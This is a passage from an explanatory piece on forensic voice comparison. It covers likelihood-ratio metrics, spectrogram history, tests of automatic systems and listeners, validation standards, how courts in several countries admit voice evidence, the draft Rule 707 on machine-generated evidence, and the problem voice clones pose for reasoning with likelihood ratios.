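Lower Cllr values are better, and no system can reach 0. The bold system's extra confidence on the three pairs it gets right barely lowers its Cllr, but its error on the fourth raises the Cllr considerably. A system that ignored the recordings and always gave a likelihood ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of exactly 1. The bold system's Cllr is higher than that, so a court would be better off without it.

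Calibration can correct a system like this. *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) gives a worked example. In a set of training pairs, same-speaker scores form a bell curve centred on 0.5 and different-speaker scores form an equally wide one centred on −1.5. The case recordings score 0.5, where the same-speaker curve is 0.399 high and the different-speaker curve is 0.054 high, so the LR is 0.399 / 0.054, or about 7.4. In another of the paper's examples, adding a calibration stage lowers a system's Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698, which makes the system useful rather than misleading, although it is no better at telling speakers apart.

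### Reading spectrograms

Lawrence Kersta claimed 99.65 per cent correct identifications, but two groups that tried to replicate his results, in 1967 and 1968, got much higher error rates, according to Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*. Kersta also never published many of the experiments behind his wider claims. The 1968 group gave observers reference spectrograms of eight speakers and asked them to match 32 more spectrograms to those speakers or reject them as strangers. The observers recognised most of the eight, but they also accepted many of the strangers. People who did the same task by ear accepted considerably fewer. The observers had little training, so the experiment could not show how well a practised examiner would do.

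The Michigan police obtained a US Justice Department grant to test whether they could use the method. Oscar Tosi's team at Michigan State University trained 29 examiners and collected 34,996 comparisons. Some were closed trials, in which the right speaker was always among the candidates, as in Kersta's work, and others were open trials, in which the speaker might be missing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *United States v. Raymond* (1972) that open trials are closer to police work, since the caller may be someone the police haven't considered.

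Yang and colleagues report in their history of the method that, in the trials most like casework, the error rates were about 6 per cent for false identifications and 13 per cent for false eliminations when examiners had to decide every time. Tosi's team estimated that if the examiners could have given no opinion when unsure, these rates would have fallen to about 2 and 5 per cent, but the examiners would have decided only 74 per cent of the comparisons.

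The error rate in that estimate is lower because the examiners can decline to judge hard pairs, not because they are better at reading spectrograms. Suppose an examiner judges 100 pairs and gets ten wrong. If he may pass on the 40 hardest, and those include eight of his mistakes, he makes two mistakes in 60 decisions and his error rate drops from 10 per cent to about 3. Declining to answer is often right, and a court should want examiners who know when to do it. But an error rate means little unless the examiner also reports how often he gave no answer, and a rate measured on easy cases doesn't show how he would do on a hard one.

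In a 1986 FBI survey of 2,000 comparisons by the bureau's own examiners, the false identification rate was 0.31 per cent and the false elimination rate was 0.53 per cent. The examiners reached a decision in only 34.8 per cent of the comparisons, or about 700. The comparisons came from real investigations, where nobody knows for certain who was speaking. A mistake counted only if other evidence revealed it, so the true error rates were probably higher.

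Bruce Koenig, the FBI agent who published the survey, wrote seven years later in *Selected Topics in Forensic Voice Identification* (1993) that the error rate under most investigative conditions was still unknown. The FBI used spectrograms for leads but did not let its examiners testify about them. Koenig also described a threat case decided in Los Angeles in 1992. Three certified examiners identified the suspect with high confidence and two others, certified by the same association, eliminated him, so at least two of the five were wrong.

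Such disagreements were likely because examiners relied heavily on personal experience and limited scientific knowledge, as the National Research Council found in its 1979 review. The method depended on the assumption that speech varies less within one person than between people, which neither theory nor representative data adequately supported. Tosi's experiment measured how often his 29 examiners were wrong on his recordings, but without knowing how voices vary in general, nobody could say how far the result would apply to other speakers and telephones.

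### Automatic systems under easy and hard conditions

Automatic systems now do far better than the spectrogram readers did, at least on standard benchmarks. Yang and colleagues cite equal error rates of 0.87 per cent for a system published in 2020 and 0.39 per cent for one published in 2024 on VoxCeleb1-O, a widely used benchmark of celebrity speech from online videos. They warn against reading either figure as a forensic error rate, because both depend on the benchmark's recordings and on how its designers paired them.

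*forensic_eval_01*, a test based on one real Australian case, is a better guide. The questioned recordings imitate a landline call with people talking in the background, saved in a compressed format. The known recordings imitate an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. All the speakers are men with Australian accents. The test set has 61 of them, which gives 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. Laboratories had to agree to submit a paper before receiving the data, which made it harder to withhold a bad result.

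In *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, Morrison and Enzinger (2019) compiled results for the best-performing version of each of ten systems. Five of the ten appear below, from the oldest technology to the newest.

| System | Technology | EER | Cllr | Part of Cllr due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR GMM-UBM | Statistical model in use from about 2000 | 13.9% | 0.576 | 0.132 |
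| Batvox 4.1 | i-vector, in use from about 2010 | 9.6% | 0.365 | 0.048 |
| Nuance 11.1 | i-vector with a neural network | 3.1% | 0.255 | 0.130 |
| VOCALISE 2019A | x-vector | 5.3% | 0.246 | 0.057 |
| Phonexia BETA4 | x-vector | 2.2% | 0.208 | 0.110 |

Newer technology did much better. The best EER, 2.2 per cent, is still more than five times the best benchmark figure, although the systems differ. How the systems rank also depends on the measure. Nuance 11.1 told speakers apart better than VOCALISE 2019A, with an EER of 3.1 per cent against 5.3, but it was less well calibrated and had a slightly worse Cllr. Phonexia BETA4 was the most accurate system in the test, but more than half of its Cllr came from calibration, so better calibration alone could lower its Cllr.

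These numbers are less precise than they look, because with 111 same-speaker pairs, a single pair changes the false rejection rate by almost a percentage point. Morrison and Enzinger add that all the results come from the conditions of one case, and that the systems might rank differently in another. One finding applies more widely. Systems adjusted with recordings from the case conditions performed better than those trained only on other data, and using more of these recordings improved the results further. A laboratory that runs good software with the default settings is therefore likely to get worse results than the published ones.

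### Short recordings, mismatches and difficult speakers

Voice comparison is much less accurate with short recordings. Basu and colleagues tested a newer system, E3FS3, on the *forensic_eval_01* recordings. With the full recordings, 46 seconds of the questioned voice and 126 of the known one, it had a Cllr of 0.21. On a smaller set of pairs with about 15 seconds from each recording, its Cllr was 0.42. They also cite a study in which an older system had an EER of 7 per cent with 20 seconds from each recording and 23 per cent with five. Many voicemails are shorter than 15 seconds. A few seconds of speech may contain only some of the speaker's vowels and consonants, so the embedding summarises only the sounds he happened to make.

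Differences between the two recordings similarly reduce accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs regular public evaluations of speaker recognition, and in 2018 it found substantial effects when recordings differed in source, channel or length. Its 2021 evaluation included pairs that compared a telephone call with a video soundtrack, and pairs in which the speaker used two different languages. In research that Yang and colleagues review, systems performed much worse when comparing normal speech with shouting or whispering, or when comparing speech to pets with reading aloud. Scores also shifted with the speaker's age when the recordings were made years apart, and the size of the shift differed between men and women and between languages.

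In the shopkeeper's case, the mismatch between an angry voicemail and a guarded interview would often help a guilty suspect by lowering his score. But calibrating the system on mismatched pairs can harm an innocent suspect if the case recordings match better than expected, because an ordinary score would then look high.

In 2025 Harrington and colleagues compared four generations of automatic systems and found that average performance improved, but some speakers stayed difficult to recognise from one generation to the next. This was partly because of the particular recordings and partly because of the speakers themselves. An overall EER of 2 per cent could therefore combine a rate close to zero for most people with a much higher one for a few. An examiner who has several recordings of the suspect can check how well the system recognises him, but this check is impossible for an unknown caller.

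### Listeners against a machine

Judges and jurors often hear the recordings and may trust their own ears more than an expert's number, partly because most people easily recognise a friend on the telephone. In the older studies that Koenig reviewed, listeners correctly identified familiar voices 92 to 100 per cent of the time from a second or more of speech. For unfamiliar voices, he expected accuracy of 78 to 83 per cent on most investigative recordings.

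People who know a group of voices well can still mistake a stranger for one of the group. In a 1978 experiment by the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, ten people tried to name 11 co-workers from their voices, and nine got all of them right. Ladefoged had also slipped in a man from outside the group. Seven of the listeners did not know him, and five of those seven identified him as a colleague. Four of the five were experienced phoneticians with doctorates.

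Basu and colleagues tested listeners on unfamiliar voices, which are the usual kind in court. They played 61 pairs of 15-second extracts from *forensic_eval_01*, 31 same-speaker and 30 different-speaker, to 169 people with university degrees: 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers. For each pair, listeners had to say how many times more likely the voices' properties were if one man was speaking than if two were, or the other way round. The researchers also ran E3FS3 on the same pairs.

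The system's Cllr was 0.42 and the best listener's was 0.51. More than half of the listeners scored 1 or worse, which means their judgements were no more useful to a court than answering "can't tell" for every pair. This was true of 30 of the 53 Australians, 33 of the 61 North Americans and 41 of the 55 Spanish speakers, in line with earlier findings that an unfamiliar accent makes the task harder and an unfamiliar language harder still. More than 90 per cent of listeners leaned further towards "different speakers" than the system did, perhaps because one voice was recorded over a telephone line and the other in an echoing room. In a real trial, seeing the defendant in the dock might push listeners towards "same speaker" instead.

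Judged only on the direction of their answers, not the size of the numbers, every listener still did worse than the system, which was right on 87 per cent of pairs. This comparison matters because the original task was arguably unfair. Few people have ever expressed a hunch as a likelihood ratio, and badly chosen numbers make Cllr worse. One listener entered 100 for nearly every pair, whichever way he or she decided, and got a Cllr of 2.29. A reviewer suggested calibrating the listeners' answers, but the researchers replied that nobody calibrates a judge. In a separate British study, Hughes and colleagues did pool and calibrate listeners' answers, and the best result was a Cllr of 0.69, against 0.26 for an automatic system.

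A second group of 57 North Americans could listen to each pair and also see the system's LR for it. They did much better than people who only listened, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone. The person who came closest, with a Cllr of 0.43, gave answers near the system's values throughout. Only one person got more pairs right than the system, scoring 89 per cent. Basu and colleagues conclude from this that judges should rely on a validated system and not try to improve on it by listening.

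That advice fits the results, with some reservations. The listeners were paid volunteers working unsupervised at home, and a judge might take more care, although the most accurate listeners probably tried their best. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest. Geoffrey Morrison, for instance, directs a company that does forensic consulting. The advice also assumes that the examiner has chosen suitable recordings and that no one has tampered with them. A judge who plays the tape may notice a second voice or an odd cut, so there is good reason to listen even if the judge is poor at comparing speakers.

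The experiment leaves out trained phoneticians, whose methods are among the most widely used, and there is much less evidence on their accuracy than on that of software. Phoneticians took part in evaluations that NIST ran in 2010 and 2012 with pairs chosen to be difficult. In one comparison, forensic practitioners who combined listening with acoustic measurement had the same error rate as an automatic system, and in another they had a lower EER. Lay listeners in these evaluations were wrong on between 34 and 56 per cent of pairs, so training seems to help. But most participants in 2010 judged only 15 pairs, and the automatic systems of the time have long been superseded. Morrison and colleagues also cite several studies in which acoustic-phonetic methods did much worse than automatic ones. They point out that such methods are hard to test on enough pairs because each comparison takes hours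 of skilled work.

### The 2021 consensus on validation

Even when a voice comparison method has been tested well, a court must still decide whether it is accurate enough. In 2019 a dozen researchers and practitioners met to settle that question, and after many rounds of drafting they published their answer in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021). Its authors include people from police and government laboratories, statisticians and a member of a Dutch prosecutor's office.

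They recommend that an examiner choose test recordings to match the case. In each pair, one recording should resemble the questioned recording and the other the known recording, and the speakers should come from the relevant population. The test should exclude anyone whose voice was used to train or calibrate the system, because including them would make the system look more accurate than it is. If the laboratory has already validated its system under similar conditions, the examiner can use that report or, with an explanation, estimate performance from several reports. If there is no suitable report and no way to produce one, the examiner should not compare the case recordings.

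The examiner should then give the court the Cllr and a Tippett plot, which graphs every LR from the test as two curves, one for same-speaker results and one for different-speaker results. The plot can show bad calibration even when Cllr is below 1, for example if both curves sit too far to one side. An examiner who sees signs of bad calibration should also stop. The plot also helps the examiner check the LR from the case recordings. If the test produced LRs between 1/1,000 and 100, and the case recordings give 10,000, something has probably gone wrong, such as test recordings that do not resemble those in the case.

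Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical pass mark for Cllr is 1, so the output of a well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.9 should be allowed as evidence. They reason that a weak but well-calibrated system mostly produces LRs close to 1, which correctly represent the evidence as weak. Weak evidence can still be valuable in combination. Five independent items with an LR of 3 each have a combined LR of 243, which a court would lose if it excluded each item for having a small LR.

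The logic holds as long as the system is well calibrated for the case, which is the scheme's most vulnerable assumption. The examiner decides whether the test recordings are similar enough to the case recordings, and the consensus describes this decision as subjective. Under its guidance, examiners should explain the decision to the court and support it, where possible, with measurements such as noise level and length of speech. Making the decision before the system produces an LR for the suspect also leaves less room for bias. Still, two competent examiners could disagree about whether an echoing kitchen is enough like an echoing interview room, and Cllr alone would not show who was right.

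The consensus also covers less than its title suggests. Its recommendations apply only to systems that produce numerical LRs from data, measurements and statistical models, not to a phonetician who listens and reports in words. The organisers chose whom to invite. Practice has lagged behind, as Gold and French's survey of practitioners showed. Official bodies continue to push for validation. Australia and New Zealand's National Institute of Forensic Science, for example, published general guidance on validating forensic methods in September 2025.

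### How far a test result carries

Specialists disagree about how much a court can learn about a case from a laboratory test. Morrison and colleagues say that results for other populations, conditions or systems could be highly misleading, and that lawyers should not use a published study in arguments over admissibility unless it tested the same system under conditions like those of the case. By this strict standard, no one in the shopkeeper's case can use the *forensic_eval_01* results to support a system or a poor result from a noisier test to discredit it.

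The strict view guards against the error that made Kersta's figure so persuasive, but it is hard to apply. An examiner may need recordings of dozens of people with the right accent, speaking in the right way over the right equipment, and for a small dialect these may not exist. The 2021 consensus is more flexible because it lets examiners reason from existing reports, although they have to justify doing so.

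Basu and colleagues, who include Morrison, go further and say it is reasonable to extend their result to other recording conditions. However, their claim is that the machine would still be more accurate than the listener, which is safer than carrying over an error rate because noise and mismatch make the task harder for people too. Even so, the ranking can change. In one study they cite, lay listeners did better than an older automatic system on recordings shorter than about ten seconds. Newer systems handle short recordings better, but the shortest recordings in Basu and colleagues' own experiment were 15 seconds long, so their claim is well supported for a long call and less so for a brief threat.

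The same caution applies to voice cloning, because the tests in Tosi's study, in *forensic_eval_01*, and in the listening experiment used only human speech. An EER of 2.2 per cent means that the system seldom mistook one Australian man for another, but it does not measure how often the system would accept a clone of a man's voice as the man himself. A laboratory can measure that only by including clones in the test.

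## When courts admit expert voice comparison

A judge decides whether a jury may hear a piece of evidence, which is the question of its admissibility. The jurors then decide how much the admitted evidence is worth, which lawyers call its weight. In the shopkeeper's case, if the judge admits a poor voice comparison, the defence can still attack it in cross-examination. If the judge excludes it, the jurors never learn that anyone compared the voices.

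Authentication is a separate step, in which the party offering an item shows that it is what that party says it is. American federal courts require only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts those rules. The shopkeeper could normally authenticate the voicemail as a message left on his phone by testifying that he found it there. The jury can still decide that the message is a fake, as Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) explains. Authenticating the message does not establish that an expert can reliably tell whose voice is on it.

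### One report under three tests

In a hypothetical case, an examiner uses an automatic system to compare a voicemail with the suspect's police interview, and reports a likelihood ratio (LR) of 400 in favour of the speaker being the suspect rather than another local man. The laboratory had validated the system on 60 men with the right accent, comparing telephone calls with interviews, and the results were good. But the test calls lasted about 40 seconds, while the voicemail lasts 12 seconds.

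The oldest American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Under *Frye*, a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field. California and New York still use versions of this test. The result depends heavily on which scientists the judge counts and what exactly they must have accepted. Engineers have long accepted automatic speaker recognition, and the prosecutor would define the technique that broadly. The defence would define it as calculating likelihood ratios for criminal trials, and point out that forensic practitioners still disagree about methods and about how to report results. The judge might not consider the 12-second voicemail, because the test concerns acceptance of the technique, not how one examiner applied it.

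In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to assess whether scientific testimony was reliable and relevant to the dispute. The court suggested five factors for this but did not intend them as a checklist.

| *Daubert* factor | For the report | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The laboratory tested the system on recordings of known origin | None of them was as short as the voicemail |
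| Peer review and publication | Researchers have published tests of similar systems | The manufacturer may not have published how this version works |
| Known or potential error rate | The laboratory measured one | It applies to calls of about 40 seconds |
| Standards for using the method | The 2021 consensus on validation gives instructions | No American rule obliges a laboratory to follow them |
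| General acceptance | Automatic systems are in use in many countries | Practitioners disagree about methods and reporting |

Federal judges apply *Daubert* through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since an amendment in December 2023, the party calling a qualified expert has to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions: (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury, (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods, and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

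The burden of proof was not new, but Furman explains that many courts had been treating these conditions as questions of weight rather than admissibility. Such a judge would have told the defence to raise the message's 12-second length in cross-examination. Under the amended rule, the judge must decide whether the examiner applied the method reliably to such a short message. The examiner could answer the objection by cutting the test calls to 12 seconds and validating the system again. If the LR then fell from 400 to 60, the case for admitting the report would be stronger, even though the evidence would be weaker.

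### Spectrograms in American courts

American judges spent three decades arguing over spectrograms. In the California case *People v. King* (1968), a television crew had filmed a young man, his face hidden, talking about setting fires during the Watts riots of 1965. Lawrence Kersta, who had promoted the "voiceprint", testified that the voice was Edward King's. The appeal court reversed King's conviction because Kersta's method depended on his subjective reading of the spectrograms and he could not show that other scientists accepted it.

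After Oscar Tosi's large experiment in Michigan, prosecutors could cite more than Kersta's claims, and some judges admitted voice spectrograms. One was the trial judge in *United States v. Raymond*, which concerned a telephone call that lured police officers into an ambush. On appeal, in *United States v. Addison* (1974), the court held that the technique still lacked general acceptance and worried that jurors might credit scientific evidence with "mystic infallibility". It let the convictions stand because the other evidence was strong. The court also defended the *Frye* test as a way of leaving the decision to the people best qualified to make it. That argument is reasonable when judges know little about acoustics, provided that the scientists they consult are independent of the technique. That independence was lacking in *People v. Kelly* (1976), where the California Supreme Court excluded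 spectrograms partly because the only witness to their acceptance was a police examiner who had built his career on them.

In *United States v. Baller* (1975), a case about a telephoned bomb threat, a federal appeals court admitted voice spectrograms. It preferred to let juries hear scientific evidence and let lawyers attack it, unless the public had such an exaggerated idea of the evidence's accuracy that it would mislead jurors. The Massachusetts high court also admitted spectrograms that year, in *Commonwealth v. Lykus*. Another federal appeals court did so in *United States v. Williams* (1978), after considering error rates and the standards examiners followed. When the Supreme Court listed its factors for judging scientific evidence in *Daubert*, it cited appeal rulings that had admitted spectrograms to illustrate both error rates and standards.

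Published rulings between 1967 and 1999 admitted voice comparison 22 times and excluded it 15 times, according to a count cited in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017). Most of these courts therefore accepted a method that speech scientists had criticised almost from the start, partly because judges disagreed about whose acceptance mattered. *Baller* also left much to cross-examination, which works badly if the defence lawyer cannot read a spectrogram or find someone who can.

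The number of reported cases fell after the National Research Council's sceptical review of 1979. The FBI continued to use spectrograms, but only for investigative leads, until 2011, when its laboratory switched to automatic systems for the same purpose.

Courts continued to disagree for a time after *Daubert*. In *State v. Coon* (1999), the Alaska Supreme Court replaced *Frye* with a test modelled on *Daubert* and admitted spectrograms under it, though it limited the ruling on spectrograms to that case. The following year, another federal appeals court excluded them in *United States v. Bahena*, also without setting a general rule. Morrison and Thompson describe a third decision from this period, *United States v. Drones* (2000), in which a prisoner complained that his lawyer had never called a voice expert. The court found the lawyer's choice reasonable because nobody could predict whether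 a judge would admit such an expert or how well the expert would hold up under cross-examination.

### From *Angleton* to *Ahmed*

In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), prosecutors in Texas had a tape of two men planning the murder of Robert Angleton's wife and said one of the voices was his. The defence offered an expert who had listened to the recordings and compared spectrograms. After a long *Daubert* hearing, the judge excluded the evidence. She found that scientists did not widely accept the method and that even its few practitioners disputed its accuracy. Its error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions.

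The last finding did the most damage because examiners could not rebut it with Tosi's figures, which came from other recordings. State courts in Louisiana, Michigan and Vermont excluded spectrograms over the next six years. Morrison and Thompson found no reported case since *Angleton* in which the method survived a *Daubert* challenge.

In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal judge in Puerto Rico excluded a voice expert, reasoning that jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves and would not be helped by the testimony. The judge did not rule on reliability. Morrison and Thompson think the judge's confidence in jurors was misplaced, and a later listening experiment by Basu and colleagues supports their view.

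The first major test of automatic systems in court was *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism prosecution in New York. The government's examiner listened to the recordings, measured speech sounds, ran an automatic system, and combined the results into conclusions on a scale. The objections in *Angleton* did not settle whether this evidence was admissible, because the software works quite differently from a person looking at spectrograms. The court held an extensive *Daubert* hearing, but the judge never ruled because the case ended in a plea deal soon afterwards.

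*Ahmed* is therefore useful mainly for the questions it raised, and is not authority for admitting or excluding automatic systems. Morrison and Thompson examine the testimony factor by factor, including the examiner's choice of relevant population, the data he used and whether anyone had tested the method. They also consider whether he took steps to stop knowledge of the case from influencing his judgement, which is not on the *Daubert* list. Such influence is harder to check for when an examiner combines a measured LR with an impression gained by listening. Even if a laboratory has validated the software thoroughly, the software's error rate does not cover the whole procedure, including the listening, that produced the opinion the jury hears.

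### Northern Ireland and England

American courts have seldom dealt with examiners who compare voices only by listening. The phonetician Harry Hollien wrote in 2016 that such methods had satisfied *Daubert* in more than 150 cases. Morrison and Thompson knew of no ruling that admitted these methods under that standard. They asked Hollien for references and received none.

Courts in the United Kingdom have argued about voice comparison by ear more than any other method. In *R v Robb* (1991), the English Court of Appeal accepted John Baldwin's evidence, which relied on this method, even though most other phoneticians thought acoustic measurements should support it. The court reasoned that he was qualified and experienced, and that the jury could take the criticism into account.

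Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *R v O'Doherty* (2002), where the prosecution depended on the voice in an emergency call. After hearing from leading phoneticians, the court quashed the conviction. It held that prosecutors should not rely on an expert's listening without acoustic analysis, including analysis of formants. The court allowed exceptions, such as when the only question is which member of a known group said which words, or when the dispute is about accent.

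The Court of Appeal in England declined to follow this rule in *R v Flynn* (2008). That case was mainly about police officers who said they recognised voices on a covert recording, and the court was very cautious about their evidence. But it thought it neither possible nor desirable to restrict qualified experts as much as the court in Belfast had. A phonetician whose evidence a Northern Irish judge must exclude may therefore still be able to testify in England.

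*O'Doherty* gave prosecutors a clear minimum, but it is harder to say whether it was the right one. Although measuring formants makes an examiner's work easier to check, the measurements can still be poor at telling speakers apart, as they were on the German intercepted calls. An examiner can satisfy *O'Doherty* by measuring formants without ever having tested the method, but not by listening alone, even with good results in blind tests.

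In *R v Slade* (2015), the appellants offered results from an automatic system as fresh evidence, and the Court of Appeal refused to receive them. By then English practice directions required expert evidence to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. That standard sounds close to *Daubert*, and it gives a validated system a better argument for admission than Baldwin had in *Robb*. Yet English judges were doubtful about software whose errors a laboratory can measure, even though they had accepted a phonetician's untested judgement by ear in 1991.

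### Australia, China and India

Most Australian courts apply evidence statutes that allow an expert to give an opinion based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge from training, study or experience. A New South Wales court admitted spectrograms in *R v Gilmore* (1977), before those statutes existed. In *R v Tang* (2006), a case about comparing faces, the state's Court of Criminal Appeal held that judges should focus on specialised knowledge rather than reliability. The High Court then decided in *IMM v The Queen* (2016) that a judge weighing whether to exclude evidence must generally assume that the jury will accept it. A defence lawyer who objects that a voice comparison was never validated therefore has a much weaker argument in Sydney than in New York.

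In China, the Supreme People's Court's 2021 interpretation of criminal procedure law bars courts from relying on an expert opinion if the institution or examiner lacks the legal qualifications, or if the procedure or method breaks professional standards. An examiner who compares spectrograms and picks one of the five official verdicts follows such a standard. The defence can still dispute the result, but these conditions do not require proof of an error rate.

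Indian law treats the opinion of a person specially skilled in a science as relevant, now under section 39 of the evidence act of 2023. In the best-known recent dispute, *Ritesh Sinha v State of Uttar Pradesh* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a magistrate can make a suspect give a voice sample, and Parliament later wrote this power into the new criminal procedure code. The power helps the police obtain a known recording, but it does not settle how accurate the comparison must be.

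### Software without an expert

A detective with no training could run the voicemail and the interview through a program and get a printout that reads "LR = 400". If an examiner presented that result, Rule 702 would apply, because it covers software that an expert relies on. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the detective read the printout aloud, or if the prosecution filed it with a certificate describing how the computer produced it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". The hearsay rule probably would not exclude the printout, because it exists to let lawyers cross-examine whoever made a statement, which they cannot do with software.

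The committee wrote draft Rule 707 to fill this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under that version, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if it would count as expert testimony from a person. Several of the five witnesses at a January 2026 hearing raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). Of the 59 written comments the committee had received by the February deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

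Many critics thought "machine-generated" was far too broad because it could cover an email or a fax. Others saw no problem to solve yet. One person, in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), reported searching for a case in which someone offered conclusions from generative AI without an expert and finding none. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule, despite its laudable aim, would have the opposite effect and let in more unreliable testimony. The Department of Justice wanted no rule because judges can already require an expert under their general power to manage a trial.

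Federal public defenders replied that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also considered the problem current, especially in criminal trials. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, pointed out that a judge can now admit a program's analysis through a lay witness without examining its reliability.

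In May 2026 the committee considered three ways of revising the draft and preferred the middle one. The redraft would apply to "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute, and sets out the four conditions in full. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee agreed that changes this large would require a second round of public comment, and it deferred the redraft to its autumn meeting.

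The exception for validation studies suits voice comparison badly, though it makes sense for a system that does one fixed task under fixed conditions. In voice comparison, someone has to judge whether the test recordings resemble the voicemail and the interview. A published study cannot include that judgment, because it was written without knowledge of the case, and the detective with the printout could not make it either.

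Rule 707 remains a draft with no legal force. The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). A new comment period would need the approval of the committee's parent body, which next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

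The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would drop the approach altogether. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes his proposal to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The detective then couldn't repeat what the program reported, just as he couldn't repeat what a stranger had told him, unless an exception applied. That would deal with the printout, but it would add little when an examiner testifies in person, as examiners usually do, because Rule 702 already applies to that testimony.

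### When the defence alleges a clone

Suppose the suspect says a business rival cloned his voice. Some evidence supports him: hours of his speech are online, the rival had threatened to ruin him, and his own phone shows no call to the shop. The laboratory validated its system only on human speakers. The prosecution must still show under Rule 702(d) that the examiner applied the method reliably to the facts of the case.

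The prosecution can answer that experts often give opinions on assumed facts. The examiner would testify that, assuming a man spoke the message, the findings are 400 times more probable if he was the suspect than if he was some other local man. The laboratory tested that comparison. The jury would decide separately, from other evidence, whether a man spoke the message at all. This is a good argument as long as the examiner states the assumption plainly and the prosecution has evidence to support it.

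On a fair reading of Rule 702(d), the judge should exclude the examiner's opinion if it states that the suspect left the message. That opinion rules out a clone, but the laboratory never tested any clones. This gap is similar in kind to the difference between 40-second test calls and a 12-second voicemail, but it is much wider, and the prosecution has the burden of closing it.

Even the careful version may be inadmissible under Rule 702(a). If the suspect concedes that the voice sounds exactly like his and claims only that someone cloned it, neither side is arguing that another local man left the message. An LR of 400 against other local men then does not help resolve the dispute, and jurors may mistake it for evidence against cloning. If he also suggests that his brother left the message, a comparison that includes the brother is still useful.

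A bare allegation should not be enough to trigger any of this, because a defendant could make one about any recording and so keep out every voice comparison. The committee took the same view when it drafted Rule 901(c), on suspected deepfakes. Where the allegation has some support, the explanatory note to the redrafted Rule 707 is a sensible guide, although it is not law. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. The redraft's conditions are the same as Rule 702's.

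A laboratory could respond by adding clones to its test. It would copy the voices of its 60 men with several cloning programs, send the clones over a telephone network and count how many the system accepts as the real speaker. If the system accepts most of them, the examiner can reliably say that the comparison does not help to decide between the suspect and a clone. If it rejects most of them, the comparison is useful to the prosecution, though the defence could still challenge it by naming a cloning program that the laboratory did not test.

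## Why a cloned voice can pass as the same speaker

A laboratory that tests its software on clones finds out how many of them get through. There is also a general reason to expect that good ones will:

1. The usual likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable the findings are if the suspect spoke with how probable they are if another person did.
2. A good clone of the suspect reproduces the features that the examiner or the software measures.
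3. The findings are therefore roughly as probable if someone cloned the suspect as if he spoke.
4. So a high LR counts against the other people who might have spoken, but cannot by itself show whether the suspect spoke or somebody cloned him.

*Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019) states the prosecution's proposition as the claim that the questioned recording comes from the suspect. Nobody used to have to decide whether a copy of his voice counts as coming from him. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes treat "the known speaker or a deepfake?" as a different question from the usual one, and think that laboratories lack robust ways to answer it.

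The second premise is empirical and the most open to challenge. It concerns good clones, and many clones are bad. The "roughly" in the third step could mean anything from nearly as probable to a hundredth as probable, and how serious the problem is for a court depends on where in that range the true value falls.

### Three explanations instead of two

Suppose the examiner in the shopkeeper's case could assign a probability to the findings under three explanations. To use invented numbers, the findings might be 33 times as probable if the suspect left the voicemail as if another local man did, and 15 times as probable if someone cloned the suspect's voice as if another local man left the message. In a real case, the 15 would depend on the cloning program, the sample of the suspect's voice and the patience of whoever used them.

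The jurors also need a starting view of each explanation. Say that before hearing the voice evidence they think it ten times as likely that one of the other men left the message as that the suspect did, and that cloning is exactly as likely as the suspect having spoken. The prior weights are then 1 : 10 : 1. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives

suspect spoke: 1 × 33 = 33

another person spoke: 10 × 1 = 10

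someone cloned the suspect: 1 × 15 = 15

These add up to 58, so the probability that the suspect spoke is 33/58, or about 57 per cent. The table shows the result for other cloning weights.

| Prior weights (suspect : other person : clone) | Suspect spoke | Another person spoke | Someone cloned the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 : 0 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 1 : 10 : 0.1 | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 57% | 17% | 26% |
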